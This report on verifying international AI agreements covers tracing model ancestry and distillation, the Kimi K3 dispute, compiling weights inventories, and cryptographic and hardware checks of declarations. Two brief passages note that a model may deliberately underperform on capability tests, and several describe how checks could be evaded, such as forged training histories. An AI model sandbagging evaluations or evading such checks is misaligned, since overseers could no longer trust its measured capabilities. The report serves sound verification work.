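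The researchers tested more than 600 public models with between 30 million and 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts per model, the test found 80–90% of the real links, and 90–95% of the links it declared were real. Using more prompts found more real links but also produced more false ones, because the test began to pick up similarities unrelated to descent. Accuracy also depended heavily on the choice of controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, more than 90% of the declared links in the more varied group of models were false. Heavy retraining can hide a real link, and the researchers did not try the test against holders trying to avoid detection.

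Other groups have found that similar behaviour is a poor guide to ancestry. Kuditipudi and colleagues report that two models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 2's outputs were closer to those of the original Llama, which Meta had trained separately, than to those of CodeLlama, which was derived from Llama 2.

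*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests for more distinctive behaviour by selecting 40 multiple-choice questions to which the original model reliably gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model seldom gives. Shared mistakes are better evidence that models are related than shared correct answers. Across 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, the method found 87.8% of the related pairs while wrongly linking 1% of the unrelated ones. At the same rate of false links, the method of Nikolić and colleagues found 19.4%, apparently because many of the models received their prompts in different formats. When all the models received plain prompts, *Stemma* found 89.8% and the best rival method found 81.6%.

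Even with a 1% error rate, an inspector who compared one unfamiliar model with 41 declared ones would get at least one false match about a third of the time, if the errors were independent. Zhang and colleagues say that their scores should not be the sole basis for an accusation. They too assume that the holder has not adapted the model to evade the test.

Kuditipudi and colleagues offer a test whose rate of false matches can be controlled exactly. Models predict text they saw late in training slightly better than text they saw early, and developers usually shuffle their training data. If a model predicts the later documents in another developer's shuffled sequence better than the earlier ones, it almost certainly descends from that developer's model, since an unrelated model could match the order only by luck. They tested about 40 models derived from two open families, Pythia and OLMo, and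 in all but six cases the probability of such a match by chance was at most one in 100 million. The three weakest results among the Pythia models came from models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text.

The test requires the original developer's record of the order in which it trained its model on the data. Companies may refuse to disclose this, so Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest revealing the order of only some documents, such as Wikipedia articles. An agreement could require developers to keep such a record for every listed model. Keeping it would take little effort, and inspectors could use it to test a suspect model without seeing the rest of the training data.

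### Tracing a teacher

Finding a student's teacher is harder than finding a model's parent. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the output of five larger models, then tried to identify each copy's teacher. Comparing the wording of student and teacher was barely better than guessing. Patterns of grammar, such as a preference for certain sequences of nouns and verbs, identified the right teacher roughly 50–70% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for random guesses. The paper says it is unclear whether this accuracy is useful in practice, and the method assumes that the true teacher is one of the five.

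Rawat and colleagues did much better by using an earlier version of the student. They measure how well the student predicts a candidate teacher's answers, then subtract how well the earlier version predicted them. The candidate with the largest gain is the likely teacher. The subtraction corrects for teachers whose text is easy for any model to predict. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) describes a related method for tracing individual steps in a student's reasoning, which also needs the student from before distillation.

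The method identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 student models that the researchers had trained themselves. It also picked DeepSeek-R1 out of ten candidates for all seven public models known to have learned from it. In a separate trial, the signal appeared after only 32 training examples. However, the researchers assumed in these tests that one of the candidates was the teacher, whereas an inspector usually has to find out first whether any of them was.

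The results for that question were much weaker. A threshold chosen on the researchers' own student models gave the right answer in 85.5% of cases with those models but only 53.6% of cases with the public models, barely better than chance. Recalibrating it on other students of DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy on the public models to 92.9%. When calibration excluded the teacher being tested, accuracy on the researchers' own students was 60.5%. When the true teacher was then removed from the candidates, the test wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases.

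The method also depends on access to the teacher's reasoning. When the researchers used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, accuracy fell to zero. Customers of many closed models see only a summary of the reasoning, so the test is weakest for the teachers whose owners are most likely to complain. Unusual instructions to the teacher also reduced accuracy. The researchers did not test students that had several teachers or that were trained on text rewritten by a second model.

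Inspectors under an agreement could overcome some of these problems by asking for earlier checkpoints of the student from the developer's on-site record, and by running a declared teacher on a trusted cluster to obtain its full reasoning. This would help most when distillation came late in training. If a developer mixed a teacher's text into pre-training from the start, there might be no checkpoint from before the distillation to compare.

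### The dispute over Kimi K3

In July 2026 the US government publicly accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI of distillation. Moonshot had launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, on 15 July. A week later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged that the company had targeted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). According to a digest of press coverage by MINT Research, he wrote that Moonshot had "developed a sophisticated internal platform to conduct large scale distillation". He also alleged that the company had used advanced Nvidia servers that cannot legally be sold to Chinese firms.

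These claims concerned Moonshot's conduct and equipment, and the reports do not mention any test of Kimi K3 itself. In *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports that outside researchers pointed to the lack of evidence. Some called the accusations "political" or "reckless", and some argued that copyright does not protect a model's outputs in any case. A Moonshot employee replied that Fable 5 had become public only on 1 July, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days.

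The 15-day argument has two weaknesses. The US government had forced Fable 5 off the market in June, as Forlini reported in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026), so 1 July was the date it returned. Distillation also doesn't require training a model from scratch, because a developer can distill at the end of training. The student models that Rawat and colleagues tested improved after about 1,000 examples, although they were tiny compared with Kimi K3.

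Fifteen days would also be long enough to collect a great deal of text. In June Anthropic had accused another Chinese company, Alibaba, of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 28.8 million exchanges with Claude over six weeks. At that rate, 15 days would yield about 10 million exchanges. The timetable therefore does not rule out Kratsios's allegation against Moonshot, but this calculation is no evidence that the allegation is true.

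A convincing test would need material from both companies. Teacher tracing works best with a checkpoint of Kimi K3 from before the alleged distillation, which Moonshot would have to provide, and Fable 5's full reasoning, which would have to come from Anthropic. Comparing the two models' weights would be pointless, because a student need not share any with its teacher. Anthropic's account records could show who had asked Claude what, but not what Moonshot did with the answers. Neither company has much reason to give the other the material for teacher tracing, and there is no inspector both would trust with it.

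The dispute moved on before the question was answered. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were under consideration, and two members of Congress announced a joint investigation. When MINT Research compiled its digest, the Commerce Department was still investigating whether Moonshot and other companies had gained access to controlled chips. Nearly 200 start-ups urged the government not to ban Chinese open models, and Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI backed a similar letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a ban but wanted to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. By mid-August, according to MacCarthy, the industry's campaign had apparently helped keep open-weight models out of the government's voluntary safety reviews.

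### A duty that inspectors could check

An agreement could leave distilled models off the list and rely on the monitoring of chips, but this approach is weakest for small models. A distilled model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes and fits in the memory of two H100s, far fewer than the 16 that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities.

A duty to list every student of a listed model would be hard to enforce. Inspectors could test whether a model was distilled from the teacher its developer named, and would have a good chance of confirming it if they had an earlier checkpoint, but they could not rule out other teachers. Every disputed case would also become an argument about how the model was made, like the one over Kimi K3, when the parties mainly care about what it can do.

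The more workable duty is to list any model above an agreed capability level, however its developer made it. The Kimi K3 case suggests that compliance can be checked quickly. On 23 July, eight days after the launch, British and American government institutes published a joint preliminary assessment of the model's hacking abilities. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. The institutes did not need to know which model, if any, it had been distilled from. Their assessment was narrow, and the simulated network had no active defenders, but an agreement could specify a fuller set of tests. A developer might still train a model to do badly on them, so a low score is weaker evidence of a model's capability than a high one.

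Each entry should then include the model's known teachers. The developer would name every listed model whose output it had knowingly used for more than a set number of training tokens, but would not have to trace AI text picked up from the web. Inspectors could use these answers to decide which models to test first, including students that their developers had placed below the capability level. If a developer named no teacher and inspectors later found a large archive of another model's answers among its training files, they could prove the omission without a statistical test.

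## Compiling the list: who files and what each entry says

Four parties could file the entry for a model: its developer, the cloud company that stores the files, the state where they are stored, and the state where the developer is based. Only the developer can name the model's parent and teachers, estimate its training compute and calculate the hash, but it has the most to gain from leaving a model out. The cloud company knows which customer rents which machines in which building, but it often cannot read the files, because a careful developer encrypts them. The state where the files are stored can send inspectors into the building. The developer's home state can question its managers and demand its records, including records of files abroad.

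International agreements bind states, so each state is responsible for its list, no matter who compiles it. The draft by Scher and colleagues makes each party responsible for chip clusters "within their jurisdiction". That works for chips because each one is in only one country at a time, but copies of a model can be in several. If states had to report only models stored on their territory, a company could keep every copy abroad and its home state would have nothing to report, although its engineers there could still run the model. A weights clause therefore has to cover both models stored on a party's territory and models its companies control elsewhere.

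*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that organisations confidentially declare their weights, training and usage data, and training code. Companies could file with their governments, which would pass the entries on to inspectors. However, under the proposal, declarations are complete if they cover every large cluster and every large use of one. They could omit a model that nobody runs and still count as complete, so a weights inventory needs a stricter definition.

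### Two lists of the same files

The developer and its cloud company should file separately. The developer files full entries with its home state. The cloud company files a short return with the state where its machines are located. For each customer that rents a large chip cluster, the return gives the customer's name, the buildings, the amount of storage and whether the cloud company can decrypt the data. The cloud company must compile the return from its own contracts and bills, because a return copied from the developer's list could not be used to check that list.

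Suppose the example developer reports copies at sites A, B and C, and owns only A. The cloud company's return shows that it stores the developer's data at B, C and a fourth site, D. The inspectors can then ask the developer what is stored at D. The answer may be innocent, such as customer records or a forgotten backup. If the developer lists a site that the cloud company does not, the most likely explanation is a clerical mistake or a file that has moved.

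Some developers already share their weights with a partner. In October 2023 OpenAI said that it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models outside the company and "our technology partner Microsoft", according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. A double-filing rule would have required both companies to report such models, and a model listed by only one of them would have been easy to notice.

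Comparing the developer's list with the host's can reveal a missing account or building, but rarely a missing file. The example developer's 200 full saves take up 2.8 petabytes, so another 2-terabyte model would add less than 0.1%. A company that owns all its data centres has no host to file a second list, and two companies under the same government's influence might omit the same things. The comparison is most useful when the developer and host are independent of each other and based in different countries.

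### Foreign hosts, licensees, armed forces and failed companies

When a developer stores a model abroad, its home state should file the full entry and the host state should forward the cloud company's return. If the host state has not joined the agreement, inspectors have only the home state's list and no right to visit the site. The simplest rule is to forbid parties' companies from storing listed models in such countries. The draft by Scher and colleagues goes further for hardware and would bar non-parties from owning AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Taiwan's diplomatic status complicates signing, but Scher and colleagues point to a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Cloud companies there could file their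 returns through a similar arrangement.

A customer that licenses a model and receives its weights becomes a holder. The developer should name the customer in its own entry, and the customer should file a short entry that refers to the developer's and lists the customer's sites, custodian and keys. This again gives inspectors two lists to compare. A customer that only sends prompts to a model on the developer's machines holds no weights, so it doesn't file. If the developer installs a locked machine in the customer's building and keeps the keys, the building is best treated as one of the developer's sites.

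Armed forces and intelligence agencies are the hardest holders to cover. *Verification for International AI Governance* assumes that they will use AI for sensitive purposes and that future treaties might have to regulate even those uses. The openness needed to show compliance, however, may make a state less secure. The report predicts that rules for AI-enabled weapons will be harder to verify than rules for data centres, and verifiable only to a limited degree even after five years of serious effort. A drafter could therefore include military models in data centres and leave out those inside drones and missiles. Many of the models left out would probably be too small to qualify anyway.

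A shorter entry for military models is a better compromise than exempting them all. The state itself would file the entry, giving only the identifier, parent, date and a coded site. An exemption would be simpler, but any party could then take a model off the list by handing it to its army. If an agency adapted a company's model, inspectors could at least check that the parent appears on the company's list, but they couldn't do this for a model that the agency had trained from scratch.

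Military models may also end up in a few specialised buildings. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* recommends purpose-built facilities for national security work, with limited connectivity and restricted physical access. A state that used them would have few sites to list but would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors inside.

When a company fails or is sold, its files can remain in a cloud account until somebody closes it, and a liquidator may not realise that the account contains a powerful model. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) includes a principle on the end of a model's life, which covers transferring ownership as well as decommissioning. An agreement needs a binding rule that passes the duty to declare the model to the buyer, or to the liquidator if there is no buyer. If there is neither, the cloud host should report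 the account to its government. For companies that closed before the baseline date, the host's records may be the only evidence that a model still exists.

### Two forms to borrow from

The chip register in the draft by Scher and colleagues is a good template for the inventory. Within 120 days of the agreement entering into force, each party would submit the location, type and quantity of all AI chips in its larger clusters, "serial or other unique identifiers where available", and the connections between the chips. It would then update the register at least every 90 days.

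Location and type carry over to weights easily, although one model may need several locations. Quantity does not, because nobody can confirm the number of copies. Weights also have no real equivalent of a serial number. A manufacturer gives every chip its own number, so two chips with the same number reveal a mistake or a fraud. All exact copies of a file have the same hash, so the hash identifies the model but can't distinguish one copy from another.

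A weight file also has nothing equivalent to the connections between chips. An inspector wants to know whether a site has enough chips to run the model, and the chip register can show this if both registers use the same site codes. The chip register would not cover every case, because the 4-bit version of the example model runs on a cluster too small to be registered.

The draft also requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, and the technical body must approve each transfer. Developers copy models too often for this rule to cover every copy, so advance notice is practical only when a model goes to a new site or a new holder.

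The closest existing form for an entry comes from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code's *Transparency Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, signatories document each model when they place it on the market, update the document as the model changes, and keep earlier versions until ten years after the model's release. A company that modifies someone else's model documents only the modification.

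The EU's AI Office, which supervises these companies, receives this documentation only on request. It must state the legal basis and purpose of each request and may ask only for the items it strictly needs. Under the code, the information therefore stays in companies' files, and the regulator has no standing list. The code also doesn't cover models that have never reached the market.

Developers of the most capable models must send the AI Office a safety report without being asked. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the report is due by the time a model reaches the market and covers the model's available variants and versions. Companies may redact it only where national security law requires. These reports could help inspectors check a first declaration, although developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025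 into compliance.

### The fields of an entry

**Identifier.** Each entry needs a permanent number and the hash of the weights. A product name is not enough, because companies rename products and often sell several versions under one name. The EU's *Model Documentation Form* lets a provider give a web address instead of a hash if it offers the model as a service. The address identifies the service, but the company could change the model behind it. If the parties consider the hash too sensitive to file openly, they can seal it.

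**Size and format.** The entry should state the number of weights and how many bits each one uses, so that an inspector can calculate how large the file should be and how many chips the model needs. It should also mention any compressed versions.

The **parent model** field gives the entry number of the model the developer built this one from, along with any known teacher models. The EU form covers only parents already on the market, so a company that fine-tuned a secret model could write "N/A".

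**Training compute.** On the EU form, companies give the total to two significant figures and explain how they measured it. Rounding the total can hide post-training compute. If the example developer spent 2 × 10²⁶ operations on the base run and 4 × 10²⁴ on post-training a branch, the total of 2.04 × 10²⁶ rounds to 2.0 × 10²⁶, the same as the base run alone. The entry should therefore give base-run and post-training compute separately.

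**Date.** The EU form records when a model was released. An inventory needs the date the developer finished the weights, so that inspectors can compare it with the baseline date.

Each entry lists every facility that holds a copy of the weights, but not the number of copies. The 1991 START I treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union put the coordinates of declared weapons in a separate classified agreement. A weights register could likewise use site codes and keep the addresses elsewhere.

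**Custodian.** At each site, one named post-holder should be responsible for the files and for answering inspectors' questions. Without this field, the developer and the host could each refer inspectors to the other.

Each entry states who holds the decryption keys, because an encrypted model is useless without them. A cloud company that stores the encrypted files can run the model only if it also has the keys. The entry also shows whether a government that seized the building where the files are stored would gain a working model.

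**Access level.** The EU form distinguishes access to the weights from "black-box" access, in which users can only send prompts and read the answers. An inventory should also record whether a model is in public use, internal use or storage, since outsiders know least about models that have never left the company. It should state how many people can copy the full file, so that inspectors know how many they might need to interview.

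An entry for the example developer's computer-code branch might look like this, with invented dates and staff numbers:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Model 07, with the hash of its final save |
| Size and format | 1 trillion weights at 16 bits, 2 terabytes; also a 4-bit version, 500 gigabytes |
| Parent model | Model 01 (base model, step 100,000); no known teachers |
| Training compute | 2.0 × 10²⁶ operations for the base run; 4.0 × 10²⁴ for this branch |
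| Date | Finished 14 May 2027; held on the baseline date, 1 January 2028 |
| Sites | A (developer's own), B (cloud company), C (cloud company, abroad) |
| Custodian | Developer's head of infrastructure at A; cloud company's site managers at B and C |
| Decryption keys | Developer only |
| Access level | Public can send prompts; 60 staff can use the model for research; 12 can copy the full file |

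An inspector could start checking this entry without opening a file. The cloud company should have filed returns for B and C in two different countries, and Model 01 should have its own entry with an earlier date and the same base-run compute. The branch's other 24 saves should appear in the record at the developer's site.

### How a company would find its own models

A company preparing its first declaration would probably start with its training logs, which show when each run took place, which chips it used and where it saved its results. Staff would then search the storage catalogues for large files and match them to the runs. If a run has no surviving files, someone may have deleted them or moved them elsewhere. A large weights file with no matching run may be a model the company downloaded, bought or received from a partner.

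Backups need a separate search because they may still contain models that engineers believe they have deleted. Staff machines need to be searched too, since the 4-bit version of the example model would fit on many laptops. For contractors' systems, the company would have to check its contracts and transfer records and ask each firm to confirm in writing what it still holds.

Calculating the hashes also takes time. If every save of the base run and the branches is a full 14 terabytes, the example developer has to read 16.8 petabytes. This would take about 156 days over one ten-gigabit connection, longer than the 120 days that Scher and colleagues allow for chips, or about 16 days over ten connections in parallel. The developer should also file a short account of which systems it searched and how, so that inspectors can repeat part of the search and see which systems it left out.

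How hard this search would be depends on how well companies already track their weights, and there is little public evidence about that. In a 2024 report, the US research organisation RAND described five levels of security for weights. At level 2, which is meant to stop most opportunistic professional hackers, a company keeps weights only on servers. There may still be "multiple untracked copies" because researchers copy weights from one server to another. The company must either block copies that break its security rules or search for them regularly.

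At RAND's security level 3, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees, the weights are in a few central locations and only 20 people can copy them. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy, and the company records the copy. A company at level 3 could take most of its declaration from existing records, while one at level 2 would have to search its network.

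These levels are benchmarks, and RAND did not report how many companies meet them. A later RAND report on protecting research ideas says that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures needed at lower levels. This is weak evidence about weights, and a company could meet the lower levels and still have untracked copies. The 2024 report also cites an incident in which Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, 19 times the size of the example model.

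The EU code contains the clearest requirement for companies to know what they hold. Its security appendix, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, calls for "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations" where a company stores unreleased weights. It also calls for alerts when someone copies those weights to a device the company does not manage. The appendix applies only to models that EU law classes as posing systemic risk. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one the public can download, and companies can phase in the measures or use others that work equally well.

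The registry stays inside the company, so outsiders cannot judge how accurate it is. But it would list the sites that a declaration needs, and a developer that already kept one could compile its declaration much faster. An agreement could require every developer to set up a registry before the baseline date and give inspectors the right to consult it.

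## Sealing the list and checking that declared items are what they are said to be

A full inventory would be very useful to thieves and rival governments, so a party might reasonably refuse to hand it over at the start of an agreement, when it has little reason to trust the others and the deal could still collapse. But delaying gives the party time to rewrite the list, for instance by passing off a new model as one that existed on the baseline date.

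Cryptography can resolve much of this conflict. The party writes the whole list on the first day but publishes only a short code that fixes its contents. The party then reveals the entries one by one as the agreement proceeds, and anyone can check that each was on the original list and has not changed since.

### From a hash to a sealed list

The code is a hash. The hash function SHA3-256, for example, turns a file of any length into 256 bits. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash completely. Recovering an unknown file from its hash, or finding two files with the same hash, should take far more computation than anyone has.

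If an entry contained only a site code, a format and a date, a rival could uncover it by hashing every plausible combination and looking for a match. The party therefore adds a long random number, called a salt, to the entry before hashing it. The resulting hash, called a commitment, hides the entry because nobody can guess the salt, and it binds the party because the party cannot find another entry that produces the same hash.

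A party with 1,500 entries could publish 1,500 commitments, but with a hash tree it needs to publish only one hash:

1. The party makes a salted commitment for each entry and adds 548 dummies to reach 2,048, a power of two. These are the leaves of the tree.
2. It joins neighbouring leaves in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 1,024 hashes.
3. It repeats this until, after 11 rounds, a single hash remains. This is the root, and the party publishes it.

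To prove later that entry 700 was on the list, the party reveals the entry, its salt and 11 other hashes. The first of these is the leaf next to entry 700. The inspector hashes the two leaves together, combines the result with the second hash, and continues up the tree. If the final result equals the published root, the entry was on the list. The 11 hashes take up 352 bytes and reveal nothing about the other entries, except that there are at most 2,047 of them.

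A hash tree also strengthens the compromise in which the example developer files 41 entries and keeps the record of all 1,500 sets of weights at its own site. If the developer files the root of a hash tree for the full record with those entries, inspectors who visit later can tell whether the record has changed.

### A scheme designed for North Korea

The idea comes from nuclear arms control. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) is about how to encourage early declarations from states reluctant to say how many warheads they had. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) sets out a scheme for North Korea. The United States wanted a complete list of nuclear and missile sites, but North Korea feared it would serve as a target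 list.

Their tree has a leaf for each of the 151,200 points on a map grid of the country, although they expected only 100 to 200 sites, so most leaves would be commitments to "nothing here". Each real entry has two layers. The outer layer gives the type of facility, its coordinates and its status, along with a random number from the inspectors, which proves that North Korea sealed the entry after receiving it. The outer layer also contains the hash of an inner layer, which lists the warheads, missiles and nuclear material at the site. North Korea could therefore reveal a site's location first and its contents only before an inspection.

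A weights entry could also have layers. The party might reveal the model's size and training compute in the first year, and reveal its sites and key holders only when inspectors were about to visit.

The grid also lets inspectors look for omissions. If the United States suspected an unfamiliar site, it would name the coordinates and North Korea would open that leaf. The leaf would either show that the site was on the list or be empty, in which case a special inspection would follow. An AI agreement could copy this for data centres, which have coordinates, but not for files. A party could assign leaves to files by their hashes, using more compact structures that Philippe and colleagues mention for very large trees. But inspectors would then need the suspicious file itself to ask about it, whereas they can ask about a building with only a satellite photograph.

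The scheme depends on the hash function remaining secure. Researchers have produced two different PDF documents with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function. A party that could do this could prepare two versions of an entry and open whichever suited it. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several functions, perhaps one from each side, so that the seal is secure as long as any one of them is. Cryptography also can't make a party open an entry, so the agreement would need a deadline for each request and a rule that treats refusal as a breach.

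No treaty in force appears to use such an escrow, but researchers have continued to develop the idea. *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, suggests that a state could seal a declaration of its missile silos, use a public random number to choose some of them, and show by satellite that those silos are empty. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) adds zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. For AI, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from MIRI, gives the example of a rule requiring developers to commit to every checkpoint and its training data without revealing either.

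A related problem arises when two governments have collected the same software flaw for hacking. They might agree to have it repaired if they knew they both had it, but neither wants to show its collection. Reinhold, Kühn and colleagues designed ExTRUST, a system that finds the flaws several states have in common without revealing the rest. It uses multi-party computation, in which computers calculate a joint result from inputs that each keeps secret from the others. According to *Arms Control in Cyberspace*, a summary from the German research centre CROSSING, the system scales and withstands several kinds of attack but does not yet meet all its conceptual requirements.

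Parties to an AI agreement could use a similar comparison to find out whether two of them hold the same model, which would point to a licence, a leak or a theft. However, the comparison would miss any altered copy, and a party that had stolen a model could leave it out.

### Matching the file and running the model

Once a party opens an entry, inspectors can use existing technology to recompute the hash of the weights file and compare it with the one in the entry. They can't rely on the party's own computer, which could display the expected hash regardless of what the file contains, so both sides need to approve the machine that reads the file. Reading 2 terabytes over a ten-gigabit connection takes about 27 minutes, and only the 32-byte hash has to leave the room.

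Hashing the weights requires an agreed file format, because encrypting them changes the hash and saving them in 1,000 pieces produces 1,000 hashes. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for proving which model produced an answer, avoids this ambiguity by committing to the raw bits of the weights together with the rules for interpreting them. A treaty could similarly require developers to hash the decrypted weights in a standard order.

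The parties also have to decide in advance what happens when the hashes differ. Cankaya notes that a mismatch could result from cheating, a random hardware error or a fault in the checking software. Inspectors can't treat every mismatch as a violation, because false alarms would soon destroy the agreement, but the check would deter nobody if they accepted every excuse. Cankaya proposes an agreed series of increasingly detailed disclosures that ends in a finding of either error or malice.

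A matching hash proves that the file is the one the party listed, but not that the party described it accurately. A party could list 2 terabytes of random numbers as a trillion-weight model and still pass the hash check. Inspectors therefore have to run the file, and the party will want to be sure that the inspectors can't steal it.

A trusted cluster is meant to satisfy both sides. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a version in which the inspecting side supplies, secures and operates the chips, so it can believe the results. The declaring side controls the surrounding room, where it blocks radio signals, searches people as they leave, and limits the output to an agreed amount of data, such as "pass" or "fail". Inspectors could confirm that the file runs, has the declared number of weights and performs as its developer reported.

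Such a cluster uses ordinary parts, but the same report lists building one among the remaining tasks. *Verification for International AI Governance* also includes a mutually verified data centre for private computations in the scheme it considers possible within a few years.

A quicker option is to use enclaves, protected areas that already exist in some commercial chips. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains how they work. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a signing key. As software loads, the chip hashes every layer and signs a report of the hashes. Each side sends data only after checking the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and confirming that the hashes match those of the program it approved. In the scheme from *Attestable Audits* (2025), the developer encrypts its model so that only the enclave can read it, and the test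 program releases one combined result.

The UK's AI Security Institute has already used this technology in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that it slows a model with 8 billion weights by less than 7% and one with 70 billion hardly at all. But the survey adds that manufacturers achieved this partly by giving up resistance to physical attacks. A government that owns the building could carry out such attacks. Both sides must also trust the manufacturer, which would be difficult for China if the chips were American. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 specialists, says that current versions are typically unsuitable for large-scale use of models that take up several terabytes, such as the example model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that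 the gap between commercial enclaves and ones that could withstand a hostile state is substantial but narrowing.

Even a perfectly secure test can understate a model's abilities. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that either the developer or the model itself may deliberately make the model underperform. Running the file is therefore better evidence that it is a working model of the declared kind than that it is harmless.

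### Comparing the file with the model in service

If an entry lists a model as publicly available, inspectors can check whether the public service runs the declared model. They could send prompts to the service as ordinary customers, run the same prompts on the declared file in a trusted cluster, and compare the answers.

Comparing two runs of a model is hard because models usually pick each token partly at random. Both runs must use the same random numbers or always choose the most likely token. Even then, chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different results, so two runs of the same weights sometimes give different outputs. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method that allows for such differences and says the method is ready for spot checks that always take the most likely token. Inspectors would need the trusted cluster because whoever makes the comparison must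 have the weights. They would also have to know about compressed versions, since the output of a service running the 4-bit copy would not exactly match that of the 16-bit file.

Some related methods compare the model's internal calculations instead of its answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that these methods show only that the declared model could have processed the text. A provider could produce the text another way and calculate matching records afterwards.

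Enclaves could automate the comparison by hashing the weights during the test and again in service. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that this was one to four years away. *Beyond Training* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI documented no such feature for customers. However, *AViD Workshop 2026* says that Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that ties outputs to a specific set of weights.

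Zero-knowledge proofs would be better still, since nobody would have to trust a chip. The developer would commit to the weights once, as in *FlashProve-Next*, and then prove that each answer came from them. If the same commitment appeared in the sealed list, inspectors could match a service to its entry without handling the weights. But these proofs are slow. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that existing systems can take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights. They propose a faster method in which the provider seals a record of the whole calculation in a hash tree and opens only a few random parts. Secrecy is another problem. *Sable* (2026) presents a proof system that works for public models, but using the current version on a secret model would make its weights public.

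None of these methods helps with a model in storage, because it has no service to compare.

### Replaying part of the training

An entry also includes claims about the model's history, such as its parent model and the amount of computation used to train it. Inspectors can test these claims by repeating some of the training. The developer provides its saved checkpoints, training data and code. The inspectors choose two consecutive checkpoints at random, repeat the training from the earlier one, and check whether the result matches the later one.

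For the largest models, even one such test takes a lot of computation. The saves divide the example base run into 200 segments of about 10²⁴ operations each, which is the draft treaty's ceiling for training an entire new model. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 1,600 H100s would need about a week to repeat one segment. Repeating a segment of the computer-code branch would take the same cluster about a day. An agreement could reduce the work by requiring developers to save a few pairs of checkpoints only one or two steps apart.

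The repeated result will rarely match the original exactly because of small numerical differences. *OVIG* (2026) uses experiments to set a limit on how much honest runs differ and treats larger differences as suspect. Forged histories are a more serious concern. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a false record could consist mostly of genuine training, with so few false segments that a random check would probably miss them. It recommends tests that take little compute on every segment, along with proof that the starting weights and the order of the data were random, which makes a false history much harder to construct. These defences have had only limited testing and are difficult to apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates training data as it goes and nobody can fix the order beforehand.

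Proposals for AI agreements are divided on whether to use replay. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them, of which three include rerunning declared work and four include cryptographic proofs of training. Replay is least useful for a first declaration, because developers may not have kept complete records of models they trained before the agreement. It would be unfair to treat those gaps as violations, but the agreement can require full records for all later training.

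### How many entries to check

Inspectors would not have time to examine all 1,500 entries thoroughly, so they would choose a random sample. Nuclear inspectors use the following formula to decide how large a sample should be:

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here n is the number of entries to check, N is the number on the list, d is the number of false entries that the inspectors want to be able to detect, and β is the risk they accept of missing all of them. A sample of n entries misses any given false entry with probability 1 − n/N. It misses all d with probability roughly (1 − n/N)^d, and setting this equal to β gives the formula.

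Suppose 15 of the 1,500 entries are false and the inspectors want a 95% chance of finding at least one, so β is 0.05. The fifteenth root of 0.05 is about 0.819, so they need 1,500 × (1 − 0.819), or about 272 checks. If 150 entries were false, they would need only 30 checks. If only one entry were false, they would need 1,425.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula for records of data-centre traffic, which are so numerous that their exact total barely affects the result. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. When 1% of the records are false, a 95% chance of finding one requires 299 checks. The figure for the inventory is lower because inspectors working through a short list do not check the same entry twice.

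An agreement may not need a 95% chance of detection. Cankaya argues that a party that would want to hide its cheating will not cheat if the probability of detection, multiplied by what it would lose if exposed, exceeds what it stands to gain. In the example, 68 checks would give an even chance of finding a false entry.

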